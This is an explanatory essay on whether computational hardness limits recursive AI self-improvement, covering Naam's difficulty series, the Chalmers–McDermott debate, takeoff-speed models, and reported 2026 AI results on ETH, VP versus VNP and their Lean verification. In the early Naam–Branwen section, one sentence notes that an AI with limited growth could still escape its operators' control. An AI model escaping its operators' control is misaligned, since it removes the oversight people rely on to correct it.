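With linear difficulty (p = 1), each step doubles the level. With quadratic difficulty (p = 2), each level is twice the square root of the previous one, which gives Naam's revised figures. The series approaches 4, because twice the square root of 4 is 4. His original figure seems to come from taking the square root of 2, which is about 70 percent of 2, and leaving out the factor of two that let the team build a machine better than itself.

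| Work needed for level x | First four AIs | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2, 4, 8, 16 | none |
| x^1.1 | 2, 3.8, 6.7, 11.2 | 2,048 |
| x^1.5 | 2, 3.2, 4.3, 5.3 | 8 |
| x² | 2, 2.8, 3.4, 3.7 | 4 |
| x³ | 2, 2.5, 2.7, 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2ˣ | 2, 3, 3.6, 3.8 | 4 |

The ceiling is very sensitive to the exponent. If difficulty grows only slightly faster than linearly, an AI can still become two thousand times as able as its makers. Surprisingly, exponential difficulty, in the last row, has the same ceiling as quadratic difficulty. So with fixed resources, the model doesn't separate polynomial problems from exponential ones, which is the distinction P versus NP is about.

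The ceiling also depends on how able the first AI is. If the work grows as x² and the team builds an AI b times as able as itself, the series stops at b² times the team's ability. A first AI 10 percent better than the team leads to a ceiling of 1.21 times the team's ability, and one ten times better leads to a ceiling of 100 times.

Even a ceiling of 4 would be high, because level 1 stands for the whole team, and an AI at level 4 would do the research of four such teams. Naam includes everyone who contributed to the hardware, which he puts at tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of people. He doubts that the first smarter-than-human AI would come close to matching them, so starting the series at level 2 is a concession to his opponents. Branwen points out that Good and the novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularised the word "singularity", never required growth without limit. An AI whose growth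 was limited could still escape its operators' control.

Branwen also questions whether the benefits of intelligence grow in proportion to its level. People differ little on many basic tests, such as repeating digits backwards, where most can manage between three and seven. Yet small differences in ability help determine who does leading research. This may be because success often depends on several factors multiplied together. If a research project has ten stages and an AI is 10 percent better at each, its output could be about 2.6 times as high. Such an AI would rank much higher on Baumbart's scale than its score on any single stage suggests.

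### More hardware, more time and reused work

Naam notes that the chart includes hardware improvements the AI achieves itself but leaves out those that come from elsewhere. If outside hardware gives every generation H times the computing power it would otherwise have, the quadratic ceiling rises from 4 to 4H, while the exponential one barely rises.

| Computing power per generation | Ceiling if work grows as x² | Ceiling if work grows as 2ˣ |
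|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 100 | 400 | 12.3 |
| 1 million | 4 million | 26.7 |

If the hardware doubles with each generation, an AI facing quadratic difficulty reaches levels 2, 4, 8 and 16, as it would with linear difficulty and fixed hardware. Under exponential difficulty, it reaches levels 2, 4, 6 and 7.6, and eventually gains little more than one level per generation.

The ceiling also disappears if the AI is allowed extra time. Branwen suggests reading the model instead as one in which each doubling of intelligence takes more work than the last. Under quadratic difficulty, a doubling takes four times the work of the previous one, but the AI doing it is twice as fast, so it takes twice as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the AI reaches level 2 after one year, level 4 after three and level 8 after seven. It gains one level a year indefinitely. Under the 2ˣ rule, going from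 level 10 to level 11 would take about 51 years, and going from 20 to 21 about 26,000. Growth has no ceiling here either, but it soon becomes too slow to matter.

The model also makes every generation start from nothing. An AI that can copy itself could instead improve the copy and do only the additional work. Under quadratic difficulty, going from level 2 to level x would then take work proportional to x² − 4 instead of x². With the same first step and fixed time and hardware, the levels become 2, 3.5, 5.1, 6.8 and 8.6, and the gain per generation approaches 2. Quadratic difficulty therefore does not by itself make self-improvement level off, so Branwen's remark about copying undermines more than the 70 percent figure. Naam's main conclusion still holds, because steady growth is not a near-instant ascent.

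### Whether a level of intelligence is an input length

In chemistry, N measures the size of the system, so researchers can test the N² rule by simulating larger systems and timing the computer. Intelligence has no such natural unit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that people who agreed on how to rank AI systems would still have to decide what number to give each one.

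How quickly difficulty rises with an AI's level depends on the scale used to measure that level. In chess, a rating on the standard Elo scale is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which determines the odds that one player beats another. If a program gains 100 points a year, it is correct to say either that its rating rises linearly or that its odds of beating a fixed opponent are multiplied by about 1.8 each year. Similarly, if an AI needs 2ˣ units of work to reach level x, the difficulty becomes linear on a new scale that labels the same level 2ˣ.

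Baumbart's definition avoids this ambiguity, because an AI at level 2 does twice as much research in the same time as one at level 1. But this makes the level a measure of speed, unlike the length of an input. If two copies of an AI can divide the research between them without losing efficiency, doubling the level takes only a second set of computers.

P versus NP adds little to such a model. A problem that takes N² work is in P, so Naam's main example is easy by the standards of complexity theory. His series would still stop at 4 if P equalled NP but designing minds took quadratic work. If P differs from NP, that doesn't imply that each better mind is harder to design than the last, or that the difficulty rises at any particular rate.

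Some of the work of improving AI involves NP-hard problems. Chip designers have to place components and route wires, and compilers assign a program's variables to a processor's few registers, which is a form of graph colouring. A fast exact algorithm could only close the gap between today's solutions and the best possible ones. If a chip's wiring is already within 2 percent of the shortest possible length, no algorithm can shorten it by more than 2 percent. A new kind of chip or learning method might bring a much larger gain, and we can't infer how hard such inventions are to find from the hardness of wiring problems.

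### McDermott's theorem and Chalmers's reply

Drew McDermott, the computer scientist who defended the idea that the giant lookup table has a mind, tried most directly to connect self-improvement with P versus NP. He was responding to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had argued that people will probably build human-level AI within centuries. Chalmers thought that somewhat more intelligent AI would follow within decades, and then AI as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond a mouse. Part of his argument relied on "extendible" methods, which are ways of building AI that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems.

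McDermott (2012), in *Theorem (informal statement)*, claims that no such methods exist unless P equals NP. In his formal version, each step of improvement must produce a program that solves, in polynomial time, every solvable instance of an NP-complete problem up to a certain size, and this size grows with the number of steps. If the steps are quick, such a method gives a fast algorithm for the whole problem, because someone with an instance of any size could run the method until it produced a program that covers that size, and then use that program.

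This argument applies the strong form of the sceptics' claim to a sequence of machines instead of one. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) reply that an intelligence explosion requires only a program that improves itself until it vastly outperforms humans. They agree that P probably differs from NP but deny that this makes an explosion less plausible. Muehlhauser has said that McDermott accepted their reply.

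McDermott also objected that a series of ever smaller improvements can reach a limit, as Naam's does. The philosopher David Chalmers answers in *The Singularity* that his definitions required each step to be at least some fixed size, though a critic may doubt that such steps are always possible. He adds that he needed extendible methods only for the short step from human-level AI to something better. For the later steps he relies on his proportionality thesis, which says that if one system is more intelligent than another by some amount, the systems it can design are more intelligent than those the other can design by the same amount.

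Naam's quadratic series violates this thesis. The first AI is 1 level above the team, the second is 0.83 above the first, and the third is 0.54 above the second. Chalmers considers the thesis the key issue and was disappointed that none of his commentators concentrated on it. Yudkowsky calls much the same question "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking ability an AI gains by using the ability it already has to develop faster computers or better designs. Neither Chalmers nor McDermott derived the answer from complexity theory.

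Chalmers argues that even if the thesis fails, speed and numbers might be enough. He imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project. Such a being might have no better methods than people do, but it would still rank very high on Baumbart's scale if the scale measures research speed.

### Finding a better mind by search

Complexity theory would matter more if finding the program for a general intelligence were itself a hard search problem. Designers could look for a program of at most s bits that scores above some mark on a set of tests. If a computer can run the tests quickly, this search is in NP, and s measures the problem's size. General versions of this search are NP-hard. But a designer looking for human-level AI needs one good program, not a method that works for every possible set of tests, and the program doesn't have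 to be the shortest.

The existence of human beings shows that at least one such search has succeeded, but it may be weaker evidence than it seems that the search was easy. Chalmers discusses a worry, raised by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, that even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, that planet's inhabitants will see that evolution succeeded there and may wrongly conclude that it did so easily. Intelligence that evolved separately on Earth, as in octopuses, is better evidence because people would exist to ask the question even if octopuses had stayed simple. However, it does not show that evolution could easily have gone from an octopus's intelligence to a human's.

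A practical algorithm for NP-complete problems would make this search fast and might make an intelligence explosion easy. It could also make recursion unnecessary, because designers could search directly for the highest-scoring program of a given size instead of building a slightly better AI that builds another. But the program would only be as good as the tests used to score it, and testing whether a program is good at AI research might require letting it train new systems for months.

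### How fast the loop can go

Economists have a standard way to represent ideas getting harder to find. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* starts from Charles Jones's equation of 1995:

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is smaller when researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β is above 0, and is larger when new ideas become harder to find more quickly. With a fixed number of researchers, technology grows more slowly than exponentially.

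Recent models replace the human researchers with AI. On a fixed set of computers, the amount of research labour is proportional to A, which measures how efficiently the AI uses them, and A improves at a rate proportional to A^(1+λ−β). Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, each doubling of efficiency takes about 13 percent less time than the one before. If β is 0.8 instead, each takes about 23 percent longer. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so rising difficulty alone doesn't determine whether self-improvement speeds up or slows down.

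Equations like this treat improvement as continuous, but an AI company has to finish building a system before that system can help build the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of one such cycle the generation time. Suppose an AI at level A gains A² levels per cycle. Starting at level 1, it reaches levels 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. If each cycle takes a year, its level after ten years is enormous but finite. If the AI improved continuously at the same rate, the equation would give an infinite level after one year.

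Growth can approach infinity by a fixed date only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough. In an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of their own computers in two years, then again in one year, then in six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point speed in the model becomes infinite. Real cycles have a minimum length, because training a network and manufacturing chips take time, so the level cannot become infinite by a fixed date. Growth can still be faster than exponential, which the paper describes as the normal result whenever the gain per cycle rises more than in proportion to A.

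Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, a reply to Naam, imagines an AI that needs 10,000 computers to run and has 1,000 ideas for improving itself. Each idea takes 10 hours to train and two hours to test, partly to check that it hasn't damaged some other ability. Testing all the ideas one at a time would take 1.4 years, and the AI needs too many computers to test many at once. This delay has nothing to do with complexity classes, and a more intelligent AI could shorten it by choosing ideas better. If only 100 of the 1,000 were worth testing, a round would take 50 days.

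Hertling therefore agrees with Naam that a hard takeoff is unlikely, but he thinks copying makes a slower one likely. If computing power doubles every 18 months, an AI that needs 10,000 computers today will need about 100 after ten years and only one after twenty. At that point, 10,000 new computers could run 10,000 copies of the AI, even if nobody had improved the program. His argument assumes that hardware keeps improving at that rate, but it doesn't depend on how hard it is to design a better mind.

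### What past progress shows

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that predictions of an intelligence explosion rest on growth assumptions without enough support. *Summary*, a forum post condensing his case, reports that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors on a chip grew by a factor of 33 million in 50 years, but computers' intelligence did not grow by the same factor.

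Transistor counts doubled 25 times, so if each doubling adds a fixed amount of ability, computers gained 25 such amounts. Whether that is slow depends on the scale. Progress in chess is linear in rating points, but each fixed gain in rating multiplies the odds of winning. The LessWrong post *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* uses a logarithmic scale, but in its model the chance of success on any one task can rise steeply once the AI is near the required level. If each tenfold increase in computing power multiplied the odds of success by ten, a hundredfold increase would raise an AI's success rate on a task from 9 to 91 percent. Thorstad's evidence is strong against the assumption that intelligence grows in proportion to hardware, but it is less useful for predicting what a given rise in ability would let an AI do.

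Naam draws his evidence from companies such as Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then helped to design the next ones. This loop helped to produce decades of exponential growth, but the time between doublings stayed roughly constant, which shows that a strong feedback loop need not lead to runaway growth. But faster chips did not make Intel's engineers think faster, whereas the researchers in Solomonoff's example do speed up. The industry also needed more and more researchers and capital to keep up the pace, which fits Naam's view that each step was harder than the last.

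AI systems now do some AI research. They have found more efficient ways to multiply matrices, written code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve existing ones. But a steady doubling of AI ability would not show whether this feedback is strong, because ability follows the same path if difficulty rises quadratically while hardware doubles as it does if difficulty rises linearly while hardware stays fixed. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to compare how much progress the same amount of computing power and human labour brings in each generation of AI.

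## How secure the belief that P differs from NP is

AI systems have also begun to do research in complexity theory, and in the autumn of 2026 they produced two results on questions closely related to P versus NP. One weakens the general belief that problems that seem hard really are hard, and the other supports it. Neither settles P versus NP, so confidence that P differs from NP still rests on indirect evidence, most of which people gathered over the previous half-century.

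### The evidence for a difference

The most familiar argument that P differs from NP is that nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem. Many industries would profit from one, and a fast algorithm for any of the thousands of known NP-complete problems would lead to fast algorithms for all of them.

The long failure to find a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT is imperfect evidence that none exists. Researchers also worked for decades on linear programming and primality testing before finding polynomial-time algorithms, in 1979 and 2002. But for both of those problems, theorists already had short certificates for no answers as well as yes answers. Nobody has found short certificates for no answers to SAT.

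A better argument comes from how separate results fit together. Suppose an employer wants to hire as few applicants as possible who together have n required skills. Repeatedly hiring whoever adds the most missing skills takes at most about ln n times the minimum number of people, or roughly seven times for 1,000 skills. In 2014 Irit Dinur and David Steurer proved that guaranteeing a factor even one percent smaller than ln n is NP-hard. The 7/8 limit for 3-SAT has the same form. Algorithms and hardness proofs rely on quite different methods, yet they arrive at the same limits. No efficient algorithm has beaten a limit that is NP-hard to beat, though a single one would prove that P equals NP. Aaronson has compared this boundary to an invisible electric fence. If P equals NP there is no fence, and it is hard to explain why so many algorithms stop exactly there.

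Theorists have also proved that some classes differ. P is contained in NP, NP in PSPACE, and PSPACE in the class of problems solvable in exponential time. The time hierarchy theorem shows that the first and last of these differ, so at least one class in the chain must be strictly larger than the one before it. Most theorists expect that each class is strictly larger than the one before. But such expectations have been wrong before. In 1990, theorists proved that interactive proofs can establish the answer to every problem in PSPACE, far more than anyone had expected.

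William Gasarch polled theorists in 2002, 2012 and 2019 on whether P differs from NP. The share who said it does rose from 61 percent to 83 percent and then 88 percent. Among the 2019 respondents he counted as experts, it was 99 percent. The respondents were volunteers, and part of the rise may come from fewer people declining to take a side, as 22 of the 100 respondents did in 2002.

The best-known dissenter is the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who expects P to equal NP but doubts that anyone will benefit. He argues that there are so many possible polynomial-time algorithms that one of them may well work, even if nobody can ever identify it. Robertson and Seymour set a precedent by proving that fast tests exist for some properties of networks, without supplying the tests.

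In the blog post *Edward Witten, dinner table group think, and P=NP*, the physicist Motl (2018) argues that theorists should keep an open mind about whether P equals NP. That year Ewin Tang had found a fast classical algorithm for recommending products, a task many people had expected only quantum computers to do quickly. When Aaronson remarked that large polynomial factors might make Tang's algorithm slow, Motl replied that P could equal NP in the same way, with a running time such as 720 × N^196,883. For N = 2, that is about 10^59,270 steps. Such an algorithm is possible, but Tang's is weak evidence for it, because her problem was not NP-hard and a quantum algorithm had already shown that it had structure a fast algorithm could exploit.

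### Why a proof has been so hard to find

If P equalled NP, every attempt to prove that they differ would fail, as every attempt has for decades. Theorists have another explanation for these failures, which is that the methods they know provably cannot succeed.

The time hierarchy theorem relies on diagonalisation, which means constructing a problem on which every fast program gives at least one wrong answer. The argument uses programs only by running them, so it works just as well if all of them may consult the same black box. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay described one black box that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them differ:

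- If the box answers any question in PSPACE, a program can simply ask it for the solution to any NP problem, and searching is as easy as checking.
- If the box only says whether a string of n bits is the hidden one, checking a guess takes one question and finding the string takes up to 2ⁿ.

No proof of P ≠ NP can work unchanged with every black box, because P equals NP when algorithms can query at least one such black box.

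Many theorists hoped instead to separate P from NP by proving that no circuits of polynomial size solve SAT. Such a proof would suffice because, as *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) explains, small circuits can imitate any polynomial-time algorithm with little overhead. Progress has been slight, and by 2022 the best lower bound on circuit size for any explicit function of n bits was about 3.1n gates.

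In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found a reason why it is hard to prove that P differs from NP. Nearly all the known proofs that some function needs large circuits of a given kind relied on a property that most functions have but functions with small circuits of that kind lack. A program could usually test for the property quickly, given a full table of the function's values. But such a test for general circuits would break ciphers, because it would distinguish random functions from those that a cipher produces from a short secret key. So if sufficiently strong one-way functions exist, no proof of this kind can show that SAT needs large circuits.

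By then theorists had a method that avoids the black-box obstacle. It replaces "and", "or" and "not" in a formula with arithmetic and studies the resulting polynomial at values other than 0 and 1. The surprising theorem of 1990 came from this method. In 2008 Aaronson and Avi Wigderson extended the black-box argument to cover the method. The three barriers show that a proof needs some ingredient the older methods lack, not that one is impossible.

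### The 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP. It holds that for some fixed ε above 0, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with n variables in 2^(εn) steps. If ETH is true, algorithms cannot bring the base of the exponential running time, about 1.307 for the best earlier method, arbitrarily close to 1.

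On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a paper called *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, and Anthropic published a separate refutation within hours. Both algorithms count a formula's solutions, which is at least as hard as deciding whether there are any. Brunner and colleagues give the running time of both as

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

for some constant C. If C were 1, the exponent would be about 0.71n for a million variables and 0.36n for 10¹⁰⁰ variables. It keeps falling as a fraction of n, and so eventually drops below εn for every ε. But it falls very slowly. The 1.307ⁿ method has an exponent of 0.39n at every size, so even with C = 1 the new algorithms would need about 10⁷⁹ variables to overtake it.

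*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's methods with a small example. Take the conditions "A or B" and "B or C". Five of the eight settings of A, B and C satisfy both. Because the conditions share B, one cannot count the solutions to each separately and multiply. The method replaces B in the second condition with the mixture (1 − T) × B + T × C, where T is a number one can choose. Treating the conditions as arithmetic and adding up over all settings then gives 5 − 2T.

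At T = 0 the value is the true count, 5. At T = 1 the second condition becomes "C or C", which doesn't involve B, so the problem splits into two independent parts. "A or B" has three solutions and "C" has one, so the count is 3 × 1 = 3. One point and the slope determine a straight line, so the value 3 and the slope −2 at T = 1 are enough to recover the 5 at T = 0.

For a large formula, the line becomes a polynomial of higher degree, and the algorithm chooses values of T at which the formula nearly splits into small groups of variables. The groups still affect one another through a few summaries, such as how many variables in a group are true, and the algorithm tries every combination of these summaries. Computing the slopes takes the most work, because the formula splits only at the chosen values of T and not at nearby ones. OpenAI's best bound comes from another method, in an appendix, which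 combines small tables of numbers along a network.

Anthropic's algorithm also combines tables. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026), a preprint written with Claude, describes the algorithm's central problem as a network of K points in which each pair shares a string of bits. Each point has a table that assigns a number to every combination of its strings. The task is to multiply the matching entries from all the tables for each possible choice of strings, then add up the products. The algorithm rewrites the links between groups of points as a sum of simpler pieces, some with minus signs, then merges each group into one point and repeats.

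Each level of this procedure squares the number of points it can handle, K, and multiplies the exponent per bit by about 0.71. Four levels take K from 4 to 16, 256, 65,536 and then about 4.3 billion, and reduce the exponent per bit to a quarter. Because squaring K doubles its logarithm, the exponent per bit shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log K). This produces the square root in the running time and explains why the saving appears so slowly.

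### The size at which they would win

OpenAI's paper doesn't state the constant C. Dias and Lima calculate that the general bound beats trying every setting only above about 10³² variables if C is 2, 10¹²⁶ if C is 3, and 10^3,517 if C is 10. They also trace the constants through the appendix. For formulas with a limited number of conditions per variable, the guarantee doesn't beat trying every setting until the formula is too large for any computer to write down, with a number of variables and conditions that is more than a billion binary digits long.

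Older algorithms are faster than brute force, so the new ones need even larger inputs to beat them. Majdoddin estimates the input sizes from the main term of each bound, so the figures below are minimum sizes for the proved guarantees.

| Algorithm | Kind of formula | Size needed to beat older algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, as published | Any 3-SAT formula | 2^(2.2 trillion) variables |
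| Anthropic's, with Majdoddin's changes | Any 3-SAT formula | 2^(8.6 billion) variables |
| Anthropic's, as published | Counting, one condition per variable | 2^33,858 conditions |
| Anthropic's, with Majdoddin's changes | Counting, one condition per variable | 2^420 conditions |
| OpenAI's | Counting, one condition per variable | 2^(44 billion) conditions |

Even the smallest of these, 2⁴²⁰, is about 10¹²⁶, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Majdoddin also argues that better constants cannot make the approach practical, because no algorithm built from the same kind of steps would gain on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables.

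### How much hardness is left

Hundreds of papers had derived lower limits on running times from ETH, which is why a *WIRED* headline called decades of research "irrelevant". Brunner and colleagues show that most of those limits survive with a slightly smaller exponent if the older Satisfiability Hypothesis is true. For example, ETH ruled out running times much below 2^(√n) for 3-SAT formulas that can be drawn on a flat page without crossing lines, and the older hypothesis still rules out 2^(n^0.49).

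They also list weaker conjectures to use if that one is false too. The table applies their scale to an input of length L = 1,000,000.

| Running time | Steps | What such an algorithm for SAT would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2^L | 2^1,000,000 | Nothing new |
| 2^(L^0.99) | about 2^871,000 | The Satisfiability Hypothesis is false |
| 2^(√L) | 2^1,000 | The same, by a wide margin |
| 2^((log L)²) | about 2^397 | Every problem in NP has an algorithm only slightly slower than polynomial |
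| L³ | about 2^60 | P equals NP |

The new algorithms fall between the first two rows. Some problems may not benefit from them. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives examples in which the chosen points of a network must be connected. The natural translation of that requirement into a formula uses about n log n variables, and the extra factor of log n cancels the speedup.

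If the algorithms are correct, they damage the argument from failed attempts, because decades of failure to find a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT were a main reason to believe ETH. They also weaken the argument from fit slightly. The best algorithms for many problems closely matched the limits proved from ETH, yet ETH would be false. The pattern would still be nearly right, since a small change to the exponents restores it. P ≠ NP would be harder to correct in a similar way, because a problem either has a polynomial-time algorithm or it doesn't.

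### The permanent and the determinant

The other result is about arithmetic. The determinant of a two-by-two table, with a and b in the top row and c and d below, is ad − bc. Its permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both are sums of products that take one entry from each row and column, differing only in signs. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that a 13-by-13 table gives more than six billion products. Gaussian elimination, a method taught to first-year students, finds the determinant of such a table in a couple of thousand steps. The best general methods for finding the permanent of an n-by-n table take about n × 2ⁿ steps, which is roughly 100,000 for n = 13 and 5.6 × 10¹⁶ for n = 50.

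Suppose a matrix has a row for each worker and a column for each job, with a 1 where the worker can do the job and a 0 elsewhere. Its permanent is the number of ways to give each worker a different job. Finding one such assignment is easy, but Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that counting them all is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP.

Valiant measured difficulty by the size of arithmetic circuits, which start from variables and constants and can only add and multiply. A circuit can be much shorter than the written-out polynomial. For example, x² + 2xy + y² takes only two operations if one calculates x + y and multiplies it by itself. VP is the class of polynomials that have polynomial degree and circuits of polynomial size. VNP also includes the polynomials obtained by taking a polynomial in VP and summing it over every way of setting some of its variables to 0 or 1. Counting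 solutions requires sums of this kind. Valiant conjectured that VP is smaller than VNP, which in most number systems means that the permanent has no circuits of polynomial size.

Both companies published proofs of the conjecture on 23 November 2026, Anthropic about six hours before OpenAI, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*. According to kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи*, Anthropic's theorem shows that the number of operations needed to compute an m-by-m permanent grows faster than any fixed power of m. The theorem also covers circuits that only approximate the permanent. It proves the same result in every number system for a polynomial that represents round trips through a network. This second polynomial is needed because in systems where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy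 to compute.

The advance over earlier work is very large. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* gives the previous best lower bound for an explicit polynomial with t variables, on unrestricted circuits, as about t log t. For 10,000 variables, one for each entry in a 100-by-100 table, that is only about 130,000 operations. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Prove Certain Problems Are Truly Hard* (2022) reports that Nutan Limaye, Srikanth Srinivasan and Sébastien Tavenas had proved much stronger bounds, but only for circuits with a limited number of alternating layers of addition and multiplication.

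Proofs of this type have to cover every possible circuit, including ones nobody has thought of. The usual method is to find a quantity that stays small for every polynomial with a small circuit and show that it is large for the polynomial in question. The Czech site Root.cz reports in *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that many of the November results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions.

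VP ≠ VNP supports P ≠ NP because the opposite result would have counted against it. If VP had equalled VNP over finite number systems, every problem in NP would have had small circuits, which is almost as damaging to the belief in hardness as P = NP. But VP ≠ VNP does not prove P ≠ NP. An arithmetic circuit has to produce the right polynomial, whereas an ordinary program only needs the right answer for inputs made of zeros and ones, and can inspect individual bits to choose its next step. The proof therefore leaves open whether a program could solve SAT quickly. It also does not remove Razborov and Rudich's obstacle, which concerns circuits that work on bits.

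### What Lean checked and what people still have to check

OpenAI says its model found the 3-SAT algorithm on 16 October and that Lean, the proof-checking language, verified the proof a day later. *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, by the Colombian site Enter.co, reports that Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT agreed to lead an independent review. They wrote that their participation should not count as certification and asked for all the raw data, which OpenAI agreed to publish. The reviewers had announced no verdict by late November, and *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) still called the algorithms "reported".

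Lean checks that each step of a proof follows from the ones before, but not that the formal statement means what the paper claims. A theorem about running time needs a definition in Lean of what an algorithm is and what counts as a step. If a definition let a program multiply numbers with a trillion digits in one step, Lean might accept a proof that doesn't apply to real computers. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the formal version of OpenAI's theorem has a slightly slower running time than the paper's, but still fast enough to refute ETH. The theorist Stefan Szeider expects the proof to survive review, but Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) quotes him reminding readers that people must compare the Lean statement with the claim. Anthropic published Lean files for its own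 algorithm, so ETH could survive only if the formal statements in both refutations failed to match their claims.

The proofs about VP and VNP have had less human attention. Anthropic's proof is about 70 pages and 73,000 lines of Lean, and Root.cz reports that three independently written checkers accepted it. But NDTV notes that Anthropic stated in its documentation that "No human mathematician has checked the proof." OpenAI also published a Lean version of its proof, which takes a partly different approach.

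Speculation that OpenAI's 3-SAT result had consequences for cryptography remained unconfirmed. Tamindir reports that OpenAI told Williams it was reasonably sure the result broke no encryption.

### How far opinions should move

Since P = NP would make ETH false, a refutation of ETH should make P = NP more likely, by an amount that depends on what one believed before. Suppose someone gave P = NP a 2 percent chance, and thought ETH equally likely to be true or false if P differs from NP. The refutation should raise that 2 percent to about 4 percent. If they had instead given ETH only a 10 percent chance of being false if P differs from NP, it should raise it to about 17 percent.

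According to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*, Williams had long doubted ETH and felt vindicated, while Paturi was surprised. Impagliazzo was uneasy and would have preferred the discovery to come from a human who could explain the idea. Twyman's *Another AI Breakthrough* reproduces a summary written by Claude, which is second-hand evidence for the views it reports. According to that summary, Williams says computer scientists should now give more weight to P = NP, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says the two classes probably still differ. Aaronson puts the probability that P ≠ NP at 96 percent.

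The November proofs should move estimates only slightly back towards P ≠ NP, because most theorists already expected VP to differ from VNP. They had more effect on when people expect a proof of P ≠ NP. Root.cz reports that Aaronson now feels, for the first time, that one may not be far off. Varun Kanade of Oxford told RBC-Ukraine that the results might bring a solution closer, though a solution would probably need new approaches.

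### Machines that search for proofs

Deciding whether a statement has a formal proof of at most n symbols is an NP-complete problem, and finding such a proof is the task of Gödel's machine. AI systems now find proofs of theorems that had defeated people for decades. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers, which accepted every step.

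Blind search could not have found that proof. At ten characters a line, it would have 170 million characters, and with 100 possible symbols there are already 10⁶⁰ strings of length 30. Alpöge supplied a promising direction, and Claude found the proof from there. Like the shortest tour of Sweden, the proof shows that an NP-hard task can be feasible in a case that matters, even though nobody has a fast method for all cases. It is no more evidence that P equals NP than Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was. But anyone who argues that intractability will keep machines from outdoing people at research now has to explain why it did not stop Claude from doing so here.

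In Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky predicts that the methods will extend to "anything you can definitely test", which is close to the definition of NP. Understanding AI says the methods may instead work only in abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming.

Published successes are also a poor guide to how often the search for a proof fails. OpenAI reported how many problems its model had attempted for the October release, but a single announcement about a famous conjecture includes no such figure. OpenAI's mathematics advisory panel has warned of biased selection, and UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that the panel asked companies to publish information on how they choose their tasks. If models succeed only on problems that happen to suit them, a list of successes will make proof search look easier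 than it is. Yudkowsky thinks this explanation was reasonable until November but fits the Riemann Hypothesis badly, because people had named that problem in advance as a test. P versus NP is just as famous, and a company whose models had spent months failing to resolve it would have little reason to say so.

Such a failure would not show much about the problem's difficulty either. In 2016, the complexity theorist Henry Yuen left open a question about how quickly the chance of winning every copy of a quantum game shrinks as more copies are played at once. Yuen recalls in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he tried GPT-5.5 on the question and the model made little progress. About a month later, a colleague sent him an AI-written proof that began where his paper had stopped.
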